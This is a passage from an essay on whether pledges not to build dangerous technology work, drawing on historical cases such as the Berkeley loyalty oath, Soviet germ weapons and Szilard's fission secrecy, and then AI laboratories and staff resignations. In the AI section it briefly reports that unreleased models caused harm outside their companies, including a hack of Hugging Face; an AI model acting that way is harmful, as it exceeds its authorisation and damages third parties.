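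Jackson replied that he had relied on a history by Raymond Birge, the department's chairman at the time. He accepted that Serber's situation was more complex, but he read the memoir as showing that the oath was a significant factor. He also quoted an earlier biographical essay in which Crease described Serber's unhappiness at his colleagues' forced departure and wrote only that the rift "seems to have contributed" to his decision.

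Without Serber, the count would fall to five departures, including three of the four theorists. That would still be a severe loss for a leading department, especially for students who wanted to work on theory. The dispute shows how hard it is to attribute a resignation to one cause, even when the person who resigned wrote a memoir. Jack Steinberger, who left the Radiation Laboratory at about the same time, is another mixed case. Jackson (2008) noted in a longer draft of his article that Steinberger had only a one-year appointment and poor prospects of staying, though the oath surely played some part.

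### The physicist who signed and left

Panofsky's letters make his reasons much clearer. He was 31 and had tenure, and several colleagues considered him among the most promising young physicists in the country. He did not object to military work in general. During the war he had built instruments to measure the yield of the atomic bombs, and at Berkeley he had helped design an accelerator meant to produce material for nuclear weapons.

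In the spring of 1950 he turned down offers from Columbia and Harvard, and he seems to have signed the oath by June. He told his parents that little would be gained if everyone interested in pure physics "just get mad and leave". He thought resigning from one university would not change the country's politics.

His father, the art historian Erwin Panofsky, whom the Nazis had dismissed from his post in Hamburg, called this logic specious. He wrote that a person faced with a definite choice should do the right thing, whether or not it helped the cause in general. Glover later called essentially this position the Solzhenitsyn principle.

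The vote of 23 June changed the younger Panofsky's mind. He told Lawrence he was thinking of resigning, and Lawrence took him to see John Neylan, the regent who had led the campaign for dismissals. Neylan talked for two hours without persuading him. Panofsky wrote in his resignation letter that the regents' recent actions "certainly were among the determining factors".

He could accept the oath, at least for a while, but not how the regents enforced it. An employer that dismisses people for refusing a compulsory oath may therefore also lose some of those who signed, particularly those with other offers.

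Panofsky stayed in physics and moved across the bay to Stanford, where he founded the university's linear accelerator centre in 1961 and directed it until 1984. Research there led to three Nobel prizes. Kantorowicz went to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and the psychologist Erik Erikson eventually went to Harvard.

Wick had a harder time. The physics chairman at the University of Pennsylvania hired him, but the trustees overturned the appointment because Wick had refused the oath. Howard Greyber, a student waiting to write his thesis with Wick, lost almost a year, he recalled in another letter on Jackson's article (Greyber 2009). Wick found a post at Carnegie Tech in 1951. California's highest court ordered the University of California to take back the dismissed professors in 1952, but only one physicist returned to Berkeley.

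An oath at one employer thus mostly moved talent to other employers. This was a serious loss for Berkeley, but a rule meant to reduce the number of people working in a field would also have to apply where they went, such as Stanford and Carnegie Tech.

### Why did almost nobody refuse at Los Alamos?

The University of California also ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, so staff there had to sign the same oath. Kenneth Ford, who arrived in June 1950 at 24, wrote to Physics Today in 2009 that the oath had caused "hardly a ripple". As he remembered it, only 2 of some 3,000 staff declined to sign.

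Ford was one of them. Norris Bradbury, the director, told Ford that he shared his misgivings but would have to dismiss him if he didn't sign. Ford then signed because he wanted to keep working with his adviser, John Wheeler. The other was John Manley, a senior physicist who left for the University of Washington. Ford admired him for refusing to sign until, decades later, Manley's widow mentioned that Manley had already accepted the new job and so had no need to sign. If Ford's memory is right, Los Alamos may not have lost any scientists because of the oath.

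In June 1950, 157 employees and 62 faculty members had not signed, about 2 per cent of the 11,000 people whom TIME said the oath covered. Two people out of 3,000 is less than 0.1 per cent, so the gap with the rest of the university is large, though the comparison is rough.

In his reply to the letters, Jackson supposed that Los Alamos had no equivalent of the April compromise, under which a professor with a compelling reason might refuse and keep the job. The compromise may explain why some professors held out through the summer, but it cannot explain why so many had refused earlier, since the 13.5 per cent in TIME's report were holding out before anyone offered them a hearing.

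Professors also had more to defend, because the annual contract threatened their tenure. Someone like Ford, who planned to stay for a year or two, had no tenure. Professors could also act together, whereas Ford faced his director alone. Non-signers at Berkeley formed an organisation in November 1949, and by the end of February they had a defence fund and could bring 150 people to a meeting.

Selection probably mattered as well. Anyone who took a job at Los Alamos had already accepted secrecy and government vetting, so people who found political tests intolerable probably worked elsewhere. Panofsky is a partial exception because he had done secret work before, but most of the physicists at Los Alamos in 1950 had chosen to work at a weapons laboratory in peacetime.

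No one has measured how much each of these differences contributed, and the Los Alamos figure rests on one man's memory after 59 years. Still, the pattern should worry anyone who wants to restrain a dangerous technology with a compulsory oath, because the California oath drove theorists out of a university department but barely disturbed the laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. An oath that forbade weapons work would have affected Los Alamos far more, because signing it would have meant giving up the job.

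### Limits on stem cell funding

Restrictions on research are closer to a pledge not to build than compulsory oaths are, because they limit the work itself. The best-measured example is the American policy on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists at the time had to destroy embryos to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money.

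Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much this policy reduced American research. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many papers cited them each year, with separate counts for American scientists and scientists elsewhere. To allow for other changes in world science, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy did not affect RNA interference.

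To see how the method works, suppose American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells before the policy. A few years later, foreign scientists publish 200 in each field, while Americans publish 160 on RNA interference but only 80 on stem cells. The ratio of American to foreign output has fallen from 1 to 0.8 in the unaffected field and to 0.4 in the restricted one. American stem cell output is therefore half of what one would expect without the policy, though the number of papers fell by only a fifth.

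Using this comparison, Furman and colleagues found a large shortfall that shrank with time:

| Period | American stem cell output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

The August announcement can't be the main cause of the 2001 figure, because Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. They attribute the figure to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant proposals on hold. But even that uncertainty seems to have begun a little too late to halve output for the whole year. The field was small and young, so the estimate for any single year may be unreliable.

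The later shortfall is also open to question. When Furman and colleagues compared research on human embryonic stem cells with research on adult and animal stem cells, they found a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch between the two, but Americans switching to mouse cells would have made the shortfall look larger. Either the policy also hurt research on the other stem cells, perhaps in laboratories that used both, or American stem cell science was losing ground for other reasons.

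Output from the top 25 American universities fell by about 33 per cent on average and had almost fully recovered by the end of the period. Output from other American institutions fell by about 46 per cent and recovered only in part. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but showed no clear effect after that.

Money explains much of the difference. A scientist who wanted to use new cell lines had to find private funds and keep that work physically separate from government-funded work. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, which few universities could match. Even at the well-known Salk Institute in California, Fred Gage said he was "limiting my effort in this field" because of the time and resources it took, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

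These results concern papers, so they don't show how many scientists left the field or the country. They suggest that a funding restriction can slow a line of research substantially for two or three years, then have much less effect as people find ways around it. It also leaves more of the work to rich universities and their foreign partners.

The policy denied funding to scientists, most of whom disagreed with the funder's reasons and wanted to continue, whereas in the boycott of missile-defence money scientists chose to refuse the funding. People who voluntarily pledge not to build something don't want to get round their own promise, so the recovery at Harvard is a poor guide to how signers would behave, but a better one to what their colleagues would do. A similar recovery would be likely if a pledge covered only some of the people able to do the work and the rest could raise money elsewhere.

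### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

A second American restriction of the same period limited who could do the research. In 1996, Congress ordered a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American offices in 2001, it passed two more laws that restricted access to these agents and strengthened oversight of the laboratories holding them, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* explains. Agencies such as the Department of Defense added stricter rules, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*.

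The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman later warned that the rules could hinder research on vaccines and other countermeasures, leaving society more vulnerable to biological attack (summarised in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*). Relman does not oppose restrictions in general, since he later helped investigate the dangers of mirror life.

Their warning is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. Doing so is difficult because the anthrax attacks also brought much new money into the field. Laboratories could publish more papers than before even if each project took longer and cost more. Some scientists could also stop working on the listed germs while newcomers took their places. A simple count of papers or researchers would therefore miss much of the damage.

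The rules also differed in purpose from a pledge not to build, because Congress wanted anthrax research to continue, done by people it trusted. The case is relevant mainly to dual-use research, where a restriction that discourages careful scientists may also lead to fewer defences.

### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments tried paying scientists to stay out of dangerous work. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes how salaries in Russian science had plummeted, and officials feared that experts in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would sell their skills abroad. The United States and its partners set up science centres in Moscow and Kiev that gave former weapons scientists grants for peaceful research. The State Department was still managing the American side in 2009 (Congressional Research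 Service, 2009).

Refusing work can leave a person without an income, a problem that the grants addressed and pledges usually do not. A Russian physicist who turned down an offer from Iran in the 1990s might have had trouble feeding a family. A grant made refusing much easier, even for someone who was not especially principled.

For years there was little evidence on whether the programmes worked. Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but Russian grants made no such difference.

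Ball and Gerber concluded that the Western programmes worked. The result is encouraging, but the survey measured what people said they would consider, and someone who would consider an offer from North Korea may never move there. The grants were also not awarded at random, so scientists who won Western money may already have had more contacts in the West and less interest in going anywhere else. The finding about Russian grants fits that explanation, but it would also fit the idea that working with Western colleagues changed people's attitudes in a way that money alone did not.

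Reducing the share of willing scientists may also not be enough. The National Academies warned that "one or two" people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. One-fifth of Ball and Gerber's sample is about 120 people. Even a programme that persuaded half of them to stay away, a success by most standards, would leave about 60.

Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described a shift towards training foreign specialists at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998, for example, the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. Grants to individual weapons designers did not stop other departments from teaching missile technology.

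Even so, individual refusals probably mattered more here than at most American weapons laboratories. Livermore could hire another trained American when a physicist left, but a government trying to build its first bomb had few experts, so losing even one experienced designer would have hurt it. The case also suggests the most practical addition to a pledge not to build. Organisers could raise money to support signers who give up a salary, as Berkeley's non-signers and their supporters did for the professors who lost theirs.

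## Do pledges drive research into secrecy?

The Soviet Union had kept its germ weapons work secret since the 1920s, decades before it signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972. The ban therefore didn't create the secrecy, although it gave the programme's managers a reason to hide the work more carefully. Critics of pledges could cite the programme as proof that forbidden research just continues in secret, because it expanded enormously around the time of the treaty. It was the largest germ weapons programme ever built, and some of the biologists whom Western governments tried to keep out of dangerous work in the 1990s had worked in it.

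The worry about secrecy combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that forbidden work continues in secret. The second is that scientists who want to restrain a technology must hide their own results, since publishing would help people who haven't agreed to stop. The third is that rivals will notice when a field stops publishing and guess why.

### Soviet germ weapons before and after the ban

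A secret decree set up the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1928, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). International law then banned only the use of germ weapons, so the Soviet Union hid a legal programme for more than 40 years. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced in 1938 that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a germ attack in kind, civilian leaders in the Kremlin thought him grossly indiscreet.

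Sometime between 1969 and 1971, before the Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and possession of germ weapons, the leadership decided to build a much larger programme around the new techniques of genetic engineering. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

Soviet biologists went into weapons research largely to get funding. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, the new programme's main scientific promoter, knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's and probably concluded that only a military argument would win funds quickly. He reportedly said that party leaders wouldn't pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure he said it, but most of the former weapons scientists interviewed for a longer history of the programme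 agreed that Ovchinnikov's influence had been decisive.

The treaty did make the secrecy tighter. Officials classified the germ programme even more highly than the nuclear one because germ weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were about to become illegal. In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo also set up an organisation called Biopreparat to conceal weapons work behind civilian biotechnology (Davis 1999, *Nuclear blindness*). It had 52 sites and at its height probably employed at least 50,000 people, and civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. A legal weapons programme would still have needed guards and security clearances, but it would not have needed a pharmaceutical industry as cover.

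The treaty also made Western governments less watchful. Davis writes that they went "to sleep" as specialists retired or moved to other posts and intelligence desks closed. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Even after the leak, a senior British official called the threat from biological weapons nebulous. A pledge could also make people less watchful if the public assumed that a field had stopped the work because its best-known members had promised to.

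Soviet officials were just as wrong about the United States. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet weapons scientists that it was continuing. Some of the scientists found these briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that his visit had been superficial. A covert American campaign in the late 1960s had falsely implied that the United States had a hidden programme, and this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in their history, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises.

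The 1974 halt on gene splicing coincided with this expansion. Soviet scientists had begun a weapons programme based on the technique before the 1975 Asilomar meeting, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. The halt can't have caused this, since their leaders had made the decision by 1971. It also didn't stop them, because the people running the programme answered to the Soviet military rather than to their Western colleagues.

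### The gene-edited babies

The case of He Jiankui better supports the claim that a norm can cause secrecy. In November 2018 He, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also ruled it out.

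He Jiankui was eager for recognition and announced the result himself, so he did not want to keep it secret permanently. Fertility researchers normally advertise new techniques, so he likely hid the pregnancy mainly because he expected others to stop him. In this case, the norm probably did cause the secrecy, though it lasted months, compared with decades in the Soviet Union. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

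Several American scientists had known what He Jiankui was planning. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement. Mello told him privately that he disapproved and asked to be left out of it, but raised no public alarm. A promise never to edit embryos would not have required Mello to do more, because it would have covered only his own work. There was also no obvious authority to tell.

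In May 2025 three gene-therapy bodies, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year halt on heritable editing, which makes genetic changes that children pass on to their own children. Later that year the company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could be safe. A start-up can hardly attract investors and scientists while hiding its interest. Disapproval had not driven this research into secrecy, perhaps because preparatory research was still legal in many places and nobody had yet offered to create a baby with edited genes.

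### Szilard's plan for fission

Leo Szilard's 1939 campaign is a test case for whether restraint requires scientists to withhold results. He had worried since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If each split atom released particles that split more than one other atom, the reaction could grow into an enormous explosion. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* that his British colleagues were unenthusiastic because they found scientific secrecy alien and thought his scheme for a chain reaction unworkable, which it was at that point.

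Uranium fission was discovered in December 1938. The important question was now whether a splitting uranium atom released neutrons, which could split other atoms. Szilard raised the need for secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought they should assume the worst.

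On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling him that nothing should be published if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, Szilard wrote more tentatively that steps should perhaps be taken and that he might send a cable later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about the same research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

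Szilard didn't give up. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and he and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to go along with the majority and delay the Columbia group's papers. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so the date of arrival would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan dealt with the two biggest drawbacks of silence for a scientist, losing credit and losing touch with other people's work.

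Support came quickly. Two prominent British physicists agreed to help, a group in Washington promised to hold back future results, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers, also agreed. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but agreed too, so only the French had not.

Joliot-Curie rejected the proposal on about 6 April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues also expected others to publish, and they needed credit for the discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected much sooner than a bomb. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees with little standing, because no leading American had written in support. Even if everyone agreed to it, they doubted that manuscripts passing among four countries would stay out of German hands.

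The French also refused partly because they thought the secret was already out. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had found the same neutrons. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, attributes the refusal only to the publication of one letter. It also lists Fermi among the physicists behind the ban, although he resisted it at almost every step. Weart worked from the original cables and letters, and his longer list of reasons is more convincing.

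Joliot-Curie's group then published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Within weeks, a British physicist had warned his government and three German scientists had written to theirs. The paper prompted official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Joliot-Curie had argued that others would publish anyway, but this argument was weaker than he knew, because the only other group doing a similar experiment was at Columbia and had already offered to wait.

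### How the physicists finally kept quiet

Physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. Szilard saw that this was a lot to ask of someone without a reputation, so he suggested a fund to pay young physicists extra for not publishing. The government wasn't interested, and in April 1940 an admiral told the scientists to arrange whatever censorship they wanted among themselves.

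One result they kept back may have been very valuable. Anderson and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, decided in Szilard's favour. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

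The ban became nearly complete that June, after two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with bombs, published a finding that pointed towards plutonium. Protests then helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through, circulated sensitive ones to a few readers, and promised to publish them later with their original dates. John Tate, the journal's editor, sent a group of withheld papers to press in March 1946, according to APS News (2024).

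This restraint succeeded, but it was not a refusal to build anything. Szilard wanted the United States to investigate a bomb before Germany could, and the physicists who hid their results kept producing more. Researchers who stop working on a weapon soon have fewer new results to hide. The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria even published the dangers in detail, which was a reasonable risk at that stage. Withholding results matters most when researchers stop late and already know something that would save a rival years of work.

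### What Flyorov noticed

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. People who doubt the value of scientific secrecy like this story because the halt in publication, which was meant to protect the bomb project, seems to have revealed it.

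The letter's influence is doubtful. Flyorov had already sent Igor Kurchatov, his former chief, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and received no reply. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the second letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a secret British report that a bomb was feasible, along with news of a German project. According to the New York Review of Books, this intelligence made Stalin think seriously about a bomb. Even then the work went slowly until the summer of 1945, when the Americans showed that a bomb worked.

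Flyorov's guess was also less certain than it looks in hindsight, because American physicists had other reasons to publish less. TIME reported during the war that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one and that other learned journals had also grown thin. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reader in Moscow puts the chance of an American bomb project at 10 per cent, and that such a project would have a 90 per cent chance of emptying the journals of nuclear papers. If the papers had only a 5 per cent chance of disappearing without a project, their disappearance should raise his estimate to 67 per cent. But if ordinary war work made that chance 50 per cent, his estimate should rise only to 17 per cent.

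Flyorov guessed right, but he learned only that a project probably existed. If the Americans had kept publishing, he could have read how well carbon works in a reactor and how to make plutonium. Results published in April 1939 led two countries to start official research within weeks. Three years later, the lack of publications led Flyorov to write a letter that may never have reached its addressee. This evidence suggests that withholding results reveals much less than publishing them.

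A public pledge offers an innocent explanation for why researchers have stopped publishing. Rivals who trust the pledge will learn nothing from the missing papers, but others may take it for a cover story, as the KGB claimed to do with Nixon's announcement, and step up their own work.

### Scientists who are bound to report

Joseph Rotblat thought that scientists' promises could be used against secrecy. Under his idea of societal verification, a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would require every country to make it a legal right and duty of its citizens to report suspected violations to an international authority. Scientists would be especially useful because building a bomb takes skilled people, even in a workshop that inspectors have missed. An oath of this kind would have obliged Mello to report He Jiankui as well as to refuse to take part himself.

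The arithmetic that makes pledges fragile also supports Rotblat, because one informer is enough to expose a secret. If each of 50,000 employees had a one in 10,000 chance of talking in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be over 99 per cent. With ten employees who each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be under 10 per cent. Reporting should therefore work much better against a large programme than against a small team like He's.

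Biopreparat shows that a police state can lower those chances a great deal. Its staff kept the secret for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected in 1989. A British and American team first visited its sites in January 1991. After Kanadjan Alibekov, a senior deputy director, also defected in 1992, the two governments openly challenged Russia. Insiders exposed the programme, as Rotblat would have hoped, but they had to leave the country to do it.

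A duty to report could also lead people doing forbidden work to confide in fewer colleagues. He Jiankui might have told Mello nothing if he had known that Mello would have to report it. His secret would have been less likely to come out, but he would have lost the advice of some of the people he consulted. Ordinary employees would find the duty hard to bear without a law protecting them from dismissal.

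### Keeping the strongest AI models inside

In November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, a form of restraint that would put work out of public view. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many staff no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some people at the companies and elsewhere in the field favor keeping future models internal, while others want to stop training new ones.

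The two proposals would have opposite effects on secrecy. A company that stops training models has no new ones to hide. But if it keeps training models and stops releasing them, the public loses its main way of finding out what they can do, while the company goes on using them, possibly to develop the next ones. Outside researchers could no longer test the best models, and legislators would have to rely on the company's own description.

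An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. Some unreleased models have already caused harm outside the companies that built them, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Some in the field suggest that companies could keep their best models internal and still sell products for science or mathematics.

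A pledge against *releasing* dangerous models would therefore cause secrecy directly, unlike the treaty that the Soviet Union was already planning to violate. A pledge for AI researchers should cover training. Otherwise a signer could keep it while helping to build a system that nobody outside the company sees.

A stigma against training seems unlikely, for now, to push the work into hiding at private companies, because AI companies need customers and investors and like to announce what their models achieve. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Rivals can read the proofs and learn roughly how capable the unreleased models are, though not how to build one, whereas Flyorov had to guess from missing papers.

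Staff also talk to outsiders. More than two dozen people described internal debates to one reporter, whereas it took about 15 years for a senior insider to expose Biopreparat. So far, critics have concealed their identities more than companies have concealed their work, to judge by the many anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. If disapproval grew, companies would probably publish less about their methods and describe new models more blandly long before they could conceal a whole training programme.

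A government could hide the work much more thoroughly, because it could fund training without needing customers, classify the results and prosecute employees who talked. Biopreparat's managers hid weapons research inside an apparently ordinary civilian industry. A data centre that serves paying customers would be similarly good cover, because outsiders can't easily tell which of its computers are training a new model. But a government that wanted such a model for its military would probably keep it secret whether or not researchers had signed a pledge, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons decades before any treaty banned them.

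## What would a pledge do to the staff of AI laboratories?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and called on other staff to rethink their own work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He had signed no pledge, and no group of colleagues had agreed to leave with him, but he did roughly what a pledge not to build would ask of laboratory staff. Some of his colleagues replied publicly that they agreed with him about the danger, but they kept their jobs.

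### Coxon's reasons and his colleagues' replies

Coxon was 27 and had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his complaint that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

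He didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct. He told an interviewer that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners later (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*).

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought the company was making a sincere effort but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A second team leader at the company wrote, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he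 agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

Coxon and Hubinger therefore describe the danger in similar terms but disagree about what an employee should do. A survey of how worried staff are would poorly predict how many would sign a pledge. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development, but only a handful of people have publicly resigned over the danger. One was Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, who left in February. His resignation letter drew heavily on poets and warned of interconnected crises, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026). Coxon was much more specific about the work he objected to, so his colleagues had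 a definite objection to accept or reject.

One researcher's departure can't noticeably slow a company of Anthropic's size, so any effect had to come through publicity. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). However, OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon resigned that it had recently begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

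### Who could afford to sign?

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested (become his to keep). He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Other researchers who resigned over safety, notably at Google, had spent years at their companies and had presumably kept a lot of stock. Leaving gets easier once researchers have enough vested shares to live on, but by then they have already done years of the work.

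One commenter on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. At that rate, a signer who left for six months would lose about $275,000, even if the company took them back. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which gave many employees an unusually good reason to wait before leaving.

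The wish to donate can also keep people in their jobs. An Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that the company matches donations of its shares. Relatively early employees get a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity, and later ones get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. If an early employee who plans to donate $1 million in unvested shares resigns, her chosen charities lose both that money and the $3 million match, so even someone who cares little about her own wealth may find it hard to leave.

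Even someone who is very worried about AI can be reluctant to sign a public statement about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. When a commenter asked why he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he replied that he had "snagged" on its condition about public support and wanted to think it through. He said he might still sign, and he favoured a well-designed global prohibition.

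That statement did not require him to change anything in his own career. If a pledge could put people's jobs at risk, each clause would presumably deter more potential signers, particularly those who think carefully.

### What happens if the most worried people leave?

The main argument against a walkout is that it would leave laboratories with fewer researchers who worry about AI. This is a selection effect, a change in who remains in a field because the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are deeply worried about AI, and 150 of the worried ones resign. If the laboratory replaces them with 150 people, of whom one in ten is deeply worried, it has 1,000 researchers again, but the number who are deeply worried has fallen by about two-thirds, from 200 to 65.

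Those 65 would have less influence over decisions about testing or releasing a model and be less able to tell the public what was happening. Nolan points out that Coxon's warning differed from earlier ones because people still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed it. If Hubinger had resigned a year earlier, he could not have confirmed as a current employee that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

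Carlsmith makes a similar argument about whole companies. He imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic and writes, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case." He thinks frontier companies can do useful things that outsiders cannot easily do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. This is close to the reasoning Coxon criticised.

Some evidence suggests selection between companies. Departing researchers have aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI, and Coxon, who worked at both companies, found OpenAI's staff less serious about the stakes. We would expect this if the more worried people had left. But people who worried less may have preferred OpenAI from the start, and nobody seems to have measured attitudes at either company before and after a wave of departures.

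The remark that senior staff are the most concerned is evidence against the selection argument. If it is true, worried people hold many of the senior jobs at Anthropic, rather than being a small minority who hold the others back, and the company still keeps training more powerful models. The team leader who made the remark blamed commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Worried staff may well have secured better testing and franker disclosure, which matter, but they have not persuaded the company to stop.

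A pledge would also affect people who never joined. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care about AI safety, leaving fewer for governments, non-profit organisations and other companies. If a pledge sent some of those people elsewhere, a regulator could gain staff that Anthropic lost. Whether this would be a good trade depends on whether the regulator has any power over the laboratories and can afford to hire them.

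### What happens if they stay?

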